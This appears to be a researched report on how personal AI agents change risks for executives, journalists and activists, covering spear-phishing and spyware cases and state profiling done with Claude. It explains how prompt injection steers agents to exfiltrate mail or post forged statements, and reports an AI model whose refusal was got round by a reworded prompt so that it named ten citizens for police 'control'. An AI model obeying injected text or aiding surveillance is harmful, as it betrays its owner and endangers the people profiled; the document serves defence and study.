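# Personal AI Assistants and the Security of Executives, Journalists and Activists

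## Who is targeted, and what a personal agent can do

A personal agent is an AI assistant that can act in its owner's accounts, for example by reading mail, sending messages or posting. OpenAI's ChatGPT Work and Anthropic's Cowork are commercial products of this type, and OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. An agent is useful because it can read private correspondence and act in its owner's name, and an attacker who steers it can do the same. Most owners will never interest anyone capable of such an attack, but governments, their contractors and criminals have aimed tailored attacks at executives, officials, journalists, activists and dissidents for well over a decade. How much an agent increases these people's risk depends on how such attackers work and what the agent can access.

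### People at high risk

Security researchers usually use the term "at-risk users". Warford, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, reviewed 85 papers on such people and defined them as anyone who faces elevated threats to their digital security, privacy or safety because of their activities, identity, location or relationships. The definition covers 31 categories of people, including children, refugees and survivors of partner abuse as well as reporters and campaigners. *Experiencing Apple's Lockdown Mode* (2024), a paper on a hardened setting for Apple devices, defines at-risk users as people who are more likely than usual to be attacked, who would suffer disproportionate harm from an attack, or both. Likelihood and harm don't always coincide, since a chief executive may be attacked far more often than a human rights worker and still lose less from an attack that succeeds.

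Warford and colleagues also distinguish diffuse targeting, which falls on anyone in a group, from focused targeting, in which the attacker pursues one particular person. Focused attacks were associated mostly with two of the ten risk factors in their review, relationships and prominence. Some relationships matter because an attacker can reach someone else through the person, such as a journalist's sources. Prominence makes other risks worse. Campaign workers in general hold sensitive material, for example, but attackers were more likely to target prominent politicians individually to obtain it.

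A person at high risk is someone whom a capable attacker singles out for their role, work or contacts. This term is narrower than "at-risk user" because it excludes people whose attacker is a partner or relative. Those attackers pose a different problem because they often have physical access to the victim's phone.

Executives fit the narrow definition, but this research barely covers them. None of the 31 categories includes them, although Warford and colleagues mention that executive staff are targeted because they can approve wire transfers. Government guidance fills some of the gap. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) lists politics, academia, journalism and law in its *Cyber security high risk individuals*. New Zealand's NCSC, in *Cyber security guidance for high-profile individuals*, adds people in governance roles at major listed companies and prominent members of a diaspora.

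### Targeted attacks and their stages

Most people never face this kind of attacker, partly for economic reasons. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* divides attacks into scalable ones, such as mass fraud, which take about the same effort however many victims there are, and targeted ones, which take effort for each person. A targeted attacker reaches orders of magnitude fewer people, so the victims have to be worth far more than average, and the attacker must be able to identify them in advance. Wealth and fame are good criteria for choosing victims, since a few people hold most of both. Everyone else can often neglect security without being harmed. The argument assumes that each victim takes a lot of effort, so it weakens to the extent that software can do the research and write the messages.

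Targeted attackers also try again, often with a new method. For *Social Engineering Attacks on Government Opponents*, Marczak and Paxson (2017) interviewed 30 likely targets of governments in the Middle East and the Horn of Africa. They also cite earlier cases in which attackers changed method as soon as their targets did. When targets added a second login step, attackers built fake pages that captured both the password and the code. When a campaign urged Tibetan activists to give up attachments, attackers sent links to shared files instead. One interviewee had described checking the sender and context of each message. Several weeks later, he reported opening an email from an account that impersonated a friend and contained a link to spyware.

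Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, followed ten civil society groups over four years. Its *Civil Society Organizations Face Onslaught of Persistent Computer Espionage Attacks* concluded that such groups have far fewer resources than industry or government to deal with persistent computer espionage.

A well-documented Russian campaign illustrates the usual course of an attack. In December 2023 eight agencies from five countries issued the NCSC's *Russian FSB cyber actor Star Blizzard continues worldwide spear-phishing campaigns*. Spear-phishing means deceptive messages written for a specific person or group. The agencies judged Star Blizzard almost certainly subordinate to Russia's Federal Security Service, and its targets since 2019 included academics, politicians, think tanks and defence bodies. The campaign went through five stages:

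1. Research on the person. The group used social media and professional networking sites to learn a target's interests and to find out whom the target knew.
2. Approach. It wrote as a known contact or a respected expert, and often began with a harmless exchange that could go on for some time.
3. Access. Once the target trusted the correspondent, a link led to an imitation of a genuine sign-in page. The page captured the password and also the record that keeps a user logged in. This second theft, session theft, let the group skip the second login step.
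4. Staying in. The group set up rules that forwarded the victim's mail, so that it could go on reading even after the victim changed the password.
5. Use of what was taken. It stole messages and attachments, drew new targets from the contact list, and wrote to some of them from the victim's own account.

The group mostly wrote to personal addresses, possibly to avoid the security controls on corporate networks. This is important for personal agents because people may well connect one to a private mailbox that no employer's security team monitors.

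### How a personal agent works

A conventional chatbot takes a question and returns text. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues describe people delegating multi-step tasks to agentic tools, which can use other software, inspect files, and create or change documents on their own.

A personal agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. Ordinary software around the model holds the permissions for the owner's connected accounts and provides the model with a list of tools, such as one that searches mail and another that sends it. The model can reach those accounts only through these tools. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle in which the agent works. The software first assembles a context, which contains the developer's standing instructions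 and the owner's request. The model processes the context and returns either a final answer or a call to a tool. If it returns a call, the software carries it out, adds the result to the context, and passes the full context back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) writes the agent's context at step *t* as *H*ₜ = (*T*, *A*₁…*A*ₜ₋₁, *O*₁…*O*ₜ₋₁), where *T* is the owner's task, each *A* is an action the agent has already taken, and each *O* is what came back from that action, such as the text of an email. The model draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on *H*ₜ, so the same context can lead to different actions. Every *O*, whoever wrote it, affects the next action through *H*ₜ, just as *T* does.

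An agent can also have persistent memory, a store of notes or preferences that it keeps and applies in later conversations, so something saved today can affect a task next month. Scheduled runs let it work unattended, starting at a set hour or when a message arrives. For example, an agent that sorts overnight mail at 6 a.m. will process any messages from strangers before its owner wakes up.

### Read, send and post rights

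An agent's access comes in three kinds, and each exposes something different.

Read access lets a personal agent see private data such as mail, chats, files and calendars. Misuse of that access can reveal a reporter's sources, an unannounced deal or where a dissident will be on a given day. It can also expose the user's other accounts, because many services send password resets by email. Much of a mailbox belongs in a sense to the people who wrote to its owner, and they had no say in whether an agent should process their messages.

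An agent with send rights can write to its owner's contacts. More than two-thirds of Marczak and Paxson's interviewees checked who had sent a message before they opened a link or attachment in it, but that check fails when the message comes from a friend's real account. Star Blizzard had to break into an account to send such messages. An attacker who can steer an agent with send rights can send them without stealing any password, and the owner's contacts are often at high risk themselves.

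Post rights let the agent publish under the owner's name, so an attacker who controls it can do harm without obtaining any secrets. One of Marczak and Paxson's interviewees, who worked for a Horn of Africa news outlet based abroad, said hackers had taken over his Facebook account and posted that he was working with his country's government. A claim like that can end an exiled journalist's working relationships before anyone corrects it. Similarly, a false statement posted in the name of a listed company's head could move its share price before it is corrected.

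An owner can withhold any right a task does not need, but this helps only against some attacks. He and colleagues distinguish attacks that need an extra tool from attacks that misuse a tool the task already requires. An agent with no access to payments cannot make a payment. But an agent asked to summarise some documents and publish the result must have permission to post, and the attacker needs only to change what it publishes. He and colleagues regard this second type as generally harder to defend against.

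### Prompt injection

The main technical route to such misuse is prompt injection, in which an AI system wrongly treats text from a third party as instructions. He and colleagues give the case of an owner who asks for a summary of the day's unread mail and a draft reply to each message. The agent has to load all the messages, including those from strangers. If one of them contains a command, the model receives it in the same stream as the owner's request and may carry it out. In He and colleagues' notation, the attacker has altered only one of the *O*'s, while the password, the software and the model remain intact.

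Conventional programs keep code apart from data. An agent's context mixes the two with no "enforced boundary" between them, as Choi and colleagues put it. The developer can mark which text came from the owner and which from an email, but the model takes these marks into account as more text and isn't bound by them as a program is by a locked file. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that the weakness comes from what makes these models useful, which is that they follow instructions in ordinary language from any source. Willison distinguishes prompt injection, in which the user is the victim, from jailbreaking, in which users themselves trick a model into saying something it should not.

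For a person at high risk, this changes the second and third stages of an attack. Star Blizzard had to win a person's trust and then get them to click. A message meant for an agent only has to arrive and be loaded by the agent. If the agent runs on a schedule, the attack is zero-click, meaning that the victim does not have to do anything. Attackers do not always need hidden instructions. In agent phishing, an ordinary deceptive message persuades the agent to do something its owner would not want, much as it might persuade a hurried human assistant.

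Choi and colleagues found that the best defences held prompt injection to a success rate between 0.0% and 0.7% in tests. A related attack, in which the model mistakes a stranger's text for trusted data such as a sender's name, succeeded up to 50% of the time against the same defences. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the flaws the team reported in their agents.

Average test results also overstate how well a defence works against a patient attacker. Willison says that catching 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker would have better than even odds of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts. Real attackers also learn between attempts. In He and colleagues' experiments, defences that had done well against fixed attacks failed between 29.5% and 82.0% of the time against attacks that adapted to them,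 while the researchers' own system failed 6.6% of the time with one of the models. Their adaptive attacker knew the defence completely and could watch the agent at work, which an outsider normally can't, so these rates are closer to a worst case than a forecast. Someone who wants a particular journalist's sources can't switch to an easier victim, as a mass fraudster probably would after a few failures.

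### Willison's condition for data theft

Nobody can yet rule out prompt injection. Willison argues that a system is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can then use the untrusted content to make the agent retrieve the private data and send it out, a step known as exfiltration. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents this kind of theft.

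An agent connected to a mailbox meets the first two parts at once, because the mailbox holds both the owner's secrets and messages from strangers. The remaining part is a way to send information out. Permission to send or post messages provides one, but so does almost any tool that can contact a website, even one that only loads an image, because the request itself can carry information. An agent that its owner thinks of as read-only may therefore still leak information.

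Real products have had flaws that fit this condition. Willison lists 14 cases between April 2023 and February 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and others. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025) notes the same pattern in EchoLeak, a later zero-click flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since fixed. Vendors fixed almost all of the 14 listed cases promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. Owners who assemble their own agent from separate tools have no vendor to make such fixes.

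The condition covers only data theft. An agent that can post but has no access to private data doesn't meet it, yet could still publish a forged statement, which may be worse than theft for an executive or a politician.

### How many people use such agents

Most available counts of agent users come from OpenAI, and they have risen fast. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported that Codex, an agent first built for programmers, had more than 5 million weekly users. About 20% were knowledge workers outside software development, a group growing more than three times as fast as developers. In late July, after the launch of ChatGPT Work, the two products had 10 million users combined, according to InternetUA's *Кількість користувачів агентів OpenAI сягнула 10 мільйонів після запуску ChatGPT Work* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景*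 (2026) reported that by the end of September they had more than 35 million weekly users, while ChatGPT as a whole had over 1.2 billion. That is roughly one agent user for every 34 ChatGPT users. Use in Europe is also rising but still trails other markets, according to Hale's *'The EU’s next chapter in AI is agentic'* (2026).

These numbers are a poor measure of exposure, because they omit Anthropic's, Microsoft's and open-source agents and include many programmers who may never have connected a mailbox. They also don't separate out executives, journalists or activists, and no public survey appears to do so. The closest evidence by occupation comes from inside OpenAI and concerns lawyers, who are on the NCSC's list of people at high risk. Johnston and colleagues found that the median employee in a legal role there generated 13 times as much text with Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026 as in November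 2025. Staff at an AI company are hardly typical of the profession, and the figure doesn't show whether they had given an agent access to their mail.

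## How targeted people are compromised without an agent

Attackers broke into the accounts and phones of high-risk people long before anyone could connect an AI agent to a mailbox, and they still do. An agent adds to these people's risk only if it lets attackers do something new or makes an existing attack easier. Judging that requires knowing what attackers already achieve without an agent and how much effort it takes.

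### Keir Giles and the app-specific passwords

Keir Giles studies the Russian military and Russian information operations, and is a senior associate of the Russia programme at Chatham House, a British policy institute. His work has exposed covert Russian campaigns. On 22 May 2025 he received an email inviting him to a consultation, signed by Claudie S. Weber, supposedly a US State Department official. Such invitations are routine for someone in his position. Citizen Lab reconstructed the attack in *Same Sea, New Phish* from material that Giles shared, and found no evidence that Weber exists.

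The sender used an ordinary Gmail account but copied four State Department addresses, one of them in Weber's name. Citizen Lab thinks the attacker probably invented the addresses. They were still reassuring, because a recipient might expect one of the copied officials to speak up if the invitation were false. The email also arrived during Washington working hours. Its English was fluent but rather generic, so the attacker may have used a language model to help write it, though nothing else in the case points to AI.

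Giles replied that he was interested but might not be able to make the date. The attacker, writing as "Weber", didn't press him but suggested that he register with a State Department guest platform, saying it would be useful for future meetings. The correspondence ran to more than ten exchanges over several weeks, and Giles later cited its "unhurried pacing" as one reason he had found it credible. The registration instructions came in a PDF that contained no malware and looked like a government document, with official markings and a revision history.

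The instructions concerned app-specific passwords. Some older programs, including some mail programs, can't handle a second login step, so Google and other providers let users generate separate passwords for them. The attacker persuaded Giles that he would gain access to a secure government system if he created one of these passwords and shared it. Giles first used an account that the attacker apparently didn't want, and the attacker steered him towards his other accounts. When Giles ran into technical trouble, the attacker helped him fix it. Giles eventually handed over several of these passwords, for more than one account.

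Giles's second login factor did not help, because app-specific passwords are designed to work without one. A program that uses such a password bypasses the normal sign-in, where a code would be required, and keeps its access until someone revokes the password or locks the account. Checking the web address can expose an imitation sign-in page like Star Blizzard's, but it would not have helped here, because Giles created the passwords in his real Google account and was deceived only about what they were for.

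Citizen Lab regards such methods partly as a response to security keys and more alert users, which have closed some of the older routes. It cites an analysis by Talos, the security research arm of Cisco, in which nearly half of the incidents that the Talos team had recently handled involved attempts to get round a second login factor. (That figure describes organisations that called in Talos, and says little about how often individuals face the same thing.)

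Google discovered the attack, locked the affected accounts and disabled the attacker's address. After Giles regained access, he found a notice of a suspicious login attempt on 4 June, 13 days after the first email, in one account's activity log. He has said publicly that he expects the stolen material to reappear in altered and selective form, and Citizen Lab considers this likely, given the attacker's record. If that happens, the theft of his private mail will also have damaged his public reputation, even though the attacker never posted from his accounts.

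Google's threat intelligence group attributes the attack to UNC6293, its name for an operator it describes as backed by the Russian state. It links UNC6293 to APT29, a group that analysts attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, but only with low confidence. The evidence for Russian state backing is therefore stronger than the evidence that any particular agency was involved. Google also found a second campaign by UNC6293 that used Ukrainian themes.

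This is a single case, and Citizen Lab had not seen the method before, though it expects others to copy it. But Giles knows more about Russian deception than almost anyone Russia might target, and a patient correspondent still deceived him. The access he gave away also resembles what an owner gives a personal agent, since both let a program keep entering a mailbox without a new login each time.

### Pegasus in Serbia

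The attack on Giles depended on his cooperation, but mercenary spyware often works without the target's help. It is commercial software, sold mainly to governments, that secretly takes over a phone. One of the best-known products is NSO Group's Pegasus. In 2026, investigators confirmed Pegasus infections among people connected with Serbia's student protest movement, which grew out of anti-corruption demonstrations in November 2024.

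The first confirmed victim was a student in Serbia's pro-democracy movement who had received an Apple Threat Notification, a warning Apple sends to people it believes were targeted with mercenary spyware. The SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, and Citizen Lab examined forensic traces from the student's iPhone. Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) confirmed that Pegasus was installed by a zero-click attack through iMessage, Apple's messaging service, which the student would not have noticed. The traces that Citizen Lab rates as high-confidence date from between December 2025 and January 2026, but the researchers don't rule out other infections. They believe Apple has patched the flaw. The student asked them to publish the finding without the student's name, and they also withheld the exact date.

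Pegasus gives its operator everything the phone's owner has, including notes, pictures and encrypted messages, and it can switch on the microphone and camera. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because it protects messages in transit between phones, and the spyware reads them on the phone itself, where they are decrypted. The operator gets all three rights: read, send and post. Few personal agents have close to this much access.

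A month and a half later, Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) found with high confidence that Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a well-known supporter of the students, had been hacked with Pegasus in 2026. It also reported that Apple had sent a notification to Rade Bajić, who, as a prosecutor, had investigated official corruption in a failed Belgrade project. Citizen Lab treats these notifications as high-confidence evidence that mercenary spyware has targeted the recipient, but they don't establish that the attack succeeded or that the spyware was Pegasus. The published evidence indicates only that Bajić was targeted, and the investigation continues.

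The attacks went well beyond these three people. The SHARE Foundation, with help from Citizen Lab and Amnesty International's Security Lab, has found that attackers targeted at least 14 people in Serbia with advanced spyware, including activists and opposition politicians. It observed that those cases coincided with the run-up to local elections on 29 March 2026. The true number is probably higher, since the count includes only people who learned that they were targets and sought help.

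Citizen Lab describes the targeting as part of broader state repression, which is a judgement about the campaign as a whole. Traces of Pegasus on a phone show that the spyware was used, but to identify the customer, investigators need other evidence, such as who the victims were and when their phones were infected. In Serbia, the victims and the timing are both consistent with a government interested in its domestic opponents.

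### Spyware delivered through advertisements

To attack someone through iMessage, an operator needs the person's phone number or Apple account. Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* (2026) describes a route that starts from advertising data instead. When someone opens a web page or app that carries targeted advertisements, a company such as Google usually auctions the space within a fraction of a second. The auction system broadcasts information about the person and the device to help bidders decide what to offer, and bidders can use it to infer the person's interests, movements and habits. These auctions process hundreds of billions of bids and sales a day. A spy who takes part collects data about a great many people and can display content on a chosen person's screen by winning an auction.

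According to Citizen Lab, an Israeli company called Discover-Tech provided both of these to spyware firms. It presented itself as an advertising business, but the researchers found no sign that it did legitimate advertising. Its platform, Controlium, let clients profile millions of users, identify them, and infect selected devices when an advertisement appeared. Citizen Lab named the technique AdFection.

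The researchers state with high confidence that the technique infected devices at Al Jazeera with spyware from Candiru, a company the US Commerce Department blacklisted in 2021. They describe this as the first technical demonstration that targeted advertisements had delivered zero-click mercenary spyware to real victims. Confiant, an advertising security company, published a parallel investigation at the same time.

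News reports count the victims differently. *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say* (Smalley, 2026) reports at least 45 journalists, while *How Targeted Ads Become a Pipeline for Zero-Click Mercenary Spyware* (Heer, 2026) quotes a CBC News report of at least 45 devices, infected in 2024 and 2025. The device count is safer, since one journalist may use several. *Israel Was Inside Al Jazeera’s Computers* (Eldin, 2026), a commentary by a former Al Jazeera journalist, adds that the devices were computers and that the network's own security team noticed the intrusion before calling in Citizen Lab.

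Discover-Tech's advertisements were much more widespread than its known infections. They appeared on the networks of dozens of government agencies and international organisations, including NATO, and Confiant found evidence suggesting that they also reached the US Department of Defense and the International Criminal Court. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Zero-click spyware uses ads to target reporters* mentions media organisations in at least eight countries. An advertisement can appear on a network without infecting a device, and Smalley points out that Citizen Lab did not say how many officials' devices the spyware had reached. The advertisements led millions of devices to contact Candiru's servers, probably for tracking and reconnaissance. On selected targets' devices, the spyware could record calls, turn on microphones, and copy messages and emails.

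Staff at Al Jazeera could hardly have prevented this by being careful, since the advertisements ran on sites and apps they had every reason to use. The companies that run the advertising market were better placed to stop it. Google and IAB Europe, an industry body, had approved Discover-Tech since 2020, according to *Google drops ad vendor it listed since 2020 after 45-device spyware attack* (Rijo, 2026). In four months the firm bid on 3.77 billion opportunities to show an advertisement and reached almost 200,000 apps and sites. It avoided passing malicious code directly to the companies that displayed its advertisements, so their technical checks had little to find. But its board might have raised questions, because from 2020 to 2025 it included Eric Banoun, who, as Citizen Lab notes, had co-founded two surveillance firms. Google and other large platforms have now blocked Discover-Tech,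 but the auctions work as before, and another company could try the same thing.

Controlium also automated much of the work of finding and reaching each victim, so the main remaining expense is a working exploit. Freedom of the Press Foundation called malware of this kind "extremely unusual" on 21 October 2026. A day later, Sabin (2026) reported in *Hackers are turning web browsing into a spyware trap* that criminals were doing something similar for money. The security company iVerify had found that a financial institution employee's iPhone was infected after the employee scrolled past a football advertisement on Instagram. The attackers stole login credentials and searched for cryptocurrency wallets. A second company, Report URI, found a campaign that reached iPhone users through nearly 8,000 legitimate websites.

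Both companies suspect links to China, although Report URI's founder acknowledged that the groups might only want to look Chinese. Both sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. Still, they describe specific infections, and they say the attacks worked only against particular software versions. Keeping a phone up to date therefore gives some protection against these criminals, but a well-funded spyware vendor may know of flaws that Apple hasn't yet discovered.

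### Executives and fraud in their name

The infected phone at the financial institution belonged to an employee, and nothing suggests that this person was an executive. Executives also attract criminals because they have the authority to order payments. In business email compromise, a criminal gets staff to send money by posing as someone whose payment instructions the company would follow, or by taking over that person's real account. That person may be a chief executive, a supplier or a lawyer.

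The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, ranks this fraud second among causes of loss, behind fake investments. Adams and Reese's *FBI releases 2025 Internet Crime Report*, a law firm's summary, compares the last two years:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complaints | 21,442 | 24,768 | +16% |
| Reported losses | $2.77 billion | $3.046 billion | +10% |
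| Average loss per complaint | about $129,000 | about $123,000 | −5% |

The growth thus came from more complaints, while the average loss fell slightly. CU Times' *New FBI report shows internet crimes continued to soar in 2025* (2026) reported that the FBI received more than one million complaints across all types of crime, with nearly $21 billion in losses. Business email compromise therefore accounted for about one complaint in 40 but almost 15% of the losses. Most of the money lost this way left by wire transfer, according to CyberScoop.

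These totals include only what victims report, and some companies surely prefer to say nothing. They also don't separate cases in which a criminal broke into an executive's mailbox from those in which the criminal only imitated the executive. The difference matters here because even an executive with excellent personal security can see an employee pay an impostor if the company's payment process relies on a message alone. A call to the executive on a known number would stop most such attempts, whether the email came from a false address or the real account.

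The FBI has also warned that AI-written email can mimic a chief executive, as CU Times noted. Better imitation helps criminals who don't have access to the executive's account. Someone who controlled the executive's agent would need it less, because the message would come from the executive's real address.

The FBI's data cover companies' losses and can't show how often attackers target executives' private accounts. Surveys published by companies that sell protection to executives are weak evidence of this. The sellers benefit from alarming results. People who have dealt with an attack may be more likely to respond, and "attack" can mean anything from a junk message to a theft. The respondents are often corporate security staff, who normally can't see an executive's personal mailbox and have to rely on what the executive told them. Citizen Lab is more cautious in Bajić's case and still doesn't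 describe him as hacked, even though Apple issued a warning.

There are better reasons to worry about private accounts. Star Blizzard mostly wrote to personal addresses, and the attacker who deceived Giles asked about both his work and personal accounts. Under a plan first announced in 2019, Google has been phasing out app-specific passwords for older programs on the accounts it provides to organisations, but people can still create them on personal Gmail accounts. An executive whose employer has blocked these passwords may well still be vulnerable through a personal account.

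### What the attackers gained and what failed

| Target | What the attacker gained | What failed or was missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keir Giles | Full access to several accounts | The second login factor, which app-specific passwords bypass |
| Serbian student and Vladan Đokić | Control of a phone, with messages, microphone and camera | The phone's own security; in the student's case, a flaw in iMessage |
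| Rade Bajić | Unknown; the evidence shows targeting only | Unknown |
| Al Jazeera staff | Spyware on at least 45 devices | The advertising industry's vetting, and the devices' own security |
| Companies hit by business email compromise | $3.046 billion in reported losses in 2025 | Independent confirmation of payment requests |

In the cases where the first sign of an attack is publicly known, it came from someone other than the person targeted. Google stopped the attack on Giles, Apple warned the Serbian student, and by Eldin's account Al Jazeera's security team found the infections at the network. People at high risk thus rely heavily on a company that can detect an attack from outside. Giles could at least have checked his correspondence by telephoning the State Department, while the student had nothing to check.

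The attackers also needed time or special resources to succeed. Giles's correspondent prepared false identities and documents and spent weeks on one man. Pegasus is available mainly to governments, and Candiru relied on a specialised company to place its advertisements. Connecting an agent adds comparatively little risk for a person whose phone a government can already take over, because the spyware's operator can read the same mail anyway. It adds more risk for someone whose enemies can't obtain Pegasus and lack the patience for a long deception, but know an email address that the agent reads.

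## Files on dissidents, politicians and journalists compiled with AI

Star Blizzard's attacks began with research that a person had to do for each target. Language models can now do much of it. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026), which describes people who misused Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for purposes that included spying, fraud and propaganda. Anthropic labels each operator GTG, for Generative Threat Group, followed by a number. In five of the cases, operators used Claude to profile dissidents, clergy, politicians, journalists or ordinary social media users.

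### Five profiling operations

AI saved labour most clearly in a Chinese operation against religious communities (GTG-14020). Its targets included Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, the Tibetan administration in exile, and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement outlawed in China. One operator ran four streams of work. Claude translated and summarised material in several languages and used it to fill in Chinese-language templates. Each template covered the target's activities relating to China, any scandals, and "grab handles", an official term for leverage the state could use against someone. The operator also collected birth dates, immigration dates and the floor plans of religious buildings. According to Anthropic, a single office with an AI assistant now produces thousands of investigations a month, work that once required many teams of analysts.

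In another Chinese operation (GTG-14010), Claude made up for the operator's lack of Arabic. The operator wanted informants in Syria who could report on Uyghurs serving in the new Syrian army, and had used other tools to extract conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude sorted these into profiles that noted who was short of money, separated from family or disillusioned, and who still had relatives in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China. Anthropic points out that only someone working with China's domestic security services could use those relatives as leverage. During a recruitment effort that lasted several days, Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect, translated replies as they came in, and checked the deception for mistakes. The same operator monitored Uyghur journalists abroad and planned to discredit them, particularly those at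 the *Uyghur Post*, with networks of automated accounts and mass complaints to platforms.

Three linked operations concerned what Chinese officials call "stability maintenance", the suppression of unrest and dissent (GTG-14021). Anthropic connects them to a city's cyber police, a police academy student and a local state security bureau. The bureau had Claude write daily briefings on dissidents and human rights groups abroad, then turned the procedure into a manual for its staff. It also asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. The student used Claude to produce guidance that named ten private citizens in China for "control", which could mean stopping them from petitioning the authorities, summoning them for coercive questioning, or watching their movements and communications.

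Private companies do this work as well. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account whose operator was building a surveillance product to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf region (GTG-54009). The operator gave Claude about 25 posts at a time. Claude returned each author's likely location, demographic group and political leanings, with a confidence rating for each. Human analysts would otherwise have done this sorting. Anthropic attributes the work to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor, or to someone acting for it. Anthropic's findings match a 2023 investigation by Forbidden Stories, a network of journalists, based on a leaked S2T brochure.

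Anthropic links a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood (GTG-84002) to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The campaign's operator, a single user with an AI persona, profiled 18 members of the European Parliament and several prominent journalists, and compiled dossiers on United Nations rapporteurs who had criticised the Emirates' conduct in Sudan. The operator also ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and a front organisation, and used Claude to write testimony that two people were meant to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council as independent witnesses.

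### Refusals, attribution and harm

| Case | Operator, and Anthropic's confidence | What Claude refused | Known harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uyghurs in Syria, diaspora journalists (GTG-14010) | Aligned with the Chinese government; low confidence that it was a contractor and not a state body | Covert interrogation; fake personas on a large scale | The operator contacted targets; the outcome is unknown |
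| Religious leaders (GTG-14020) | Believed to be aligned with the Chinese government; no confidence level given | No refusal recorded | None reported |
| Activists abroad, ten private citizens (GTG-14021) | Linked to local Chinese police and state security; no confidence level given | A weekly "stability maintenance" report, but a new prompt then produced the guidance naming ten people | None reported |
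| Users in Iran and the Gulf (GTG-54009) | S2T or someone acting for it; no confidence level given | No refusal recorded | None found; the product was at the pilot stage |
| Members of the European Parliament, journalists (GTG-84002) | Emirati officials; high confidence | No refusal recorded | Unknown; the dossiers may not have reached their readers |

Claude refused some of the clearly malicious requests. But most of the work was translating, summarising and formatting, which look much the same whoever asks for them. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in the stability-maintenance cases, one of which continued for many sessions without intervention. In a separate Iranian case, Claude refused explicit requests to profile people but complied with many requests for surveillance software.

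Anthropic banned the accounts in all five cases, but a ban doesn't destroy what an operator has already built. A consultant in Mali had used Claude to design a national phone-interception system, which runs on a local model and is still in place. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that some operators switched to open-source models once the company's safeguards became too much trouble. No AI company can see what operators do with those models.

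None of the five cases includes a documented arrest or assault that resulted from a file. This is only weak evidence that no harm occurred, because Anthropic can see what an operator asks Claude to do but not what a police officer does with the finished briefing. The Vancouver request is the most worrying, because the route of a march is useful mainly to someone who plans to be there or send others.

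### Cheaper surveillance and the choice of targets

Klein judges that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. The cases support this for groups. Beijing was interested in Uyghurs, Tibetans and Falun Gong long before it had language models, and Anthropic finds the same continuity in nearly every surveillance case it describes.

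It is less clear that the same *individuals* would have been targeted anyway. An agency that can compile a file in minutes, rather than several days of an analyst's time, no longer has to reserve files for people who matter to it and can cover many more of a community's members. The religious-affairs operation compiled files on cardinals, but also on private citizens, including a college instructor at an institution affiliated with Falun Gong. Anthropic doesn't say whether the unit would have had time for the instructor before it used AI. If it wouldn't have, Klein can be right about the groups even as many more of their members come under scrutiny, including some who may have reasonably assumed they were too obscure to be targeted.

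Three researchers at Citizen Lab examined the same cases with exiles and diaspora communities in mind. Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026), in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, are concerned with governments that use digital technology to intimidate and silence critics who live abroad. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community, sets out four changes that they identify:

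- Cost. AI replaces part of the work of linguists, intelligence analysts and software engineers.
- Use of open information. Diaspora communities leave a great deal of data on social media, messaging apps and the websites of their organisations. A model can combine these scraps to reconstruct someone's network, infer their politics and locate them.
- Routine. Once an office has built a model into a fixed procedure, a handful of staff can oversee a continuous stream of reports.
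- Support for action on the ground, such as physical surveillance, coercion and the recruitment of informants. The researchers note that the cases don't show that this led to physical attacks.

Their earlier interviews with affected people found that digital threats cause fear and isolation, and lead some to censor themselves or give up advocacy. People have to know they are under threat to feel these effects, but someone who never learns of a file can't take precautions.

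In spyware cases like those in Serbia, Apple and Google can notify the targets of state-backed attacks because the targets are their customers. The people profiled with Claude may not be Anthropic's customers, and the company may have no way to reach them. Pundyk and colleagues therefore recommend warning whole communities, in languages and formats their members understand. They also want AI companies to look for combinations of activity, not just incriminating words. Monitoring social media, locating people, inferring their politics and listing their vulnerabilities may each look harmless but together suggest repression. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* reports that none of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI had publicly responded by 8 November.

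All of this evidence comes from one company's view of its own users over a few months. Anthropic's report is good evidence that states and their contractors compile files this way, but it can't show how common the practice is, because Anthropic chose the cases for being notable and novel. The cases also leave out operators whom the company failed to notice and everyone who used another firm's model or ran one privately. The prominence of China and Iran may partly reflect which operators used Claude and got caught. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in being seen to catch abusers, although it did publish several failures of its own safeguards.

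### Malware that assesses its victims

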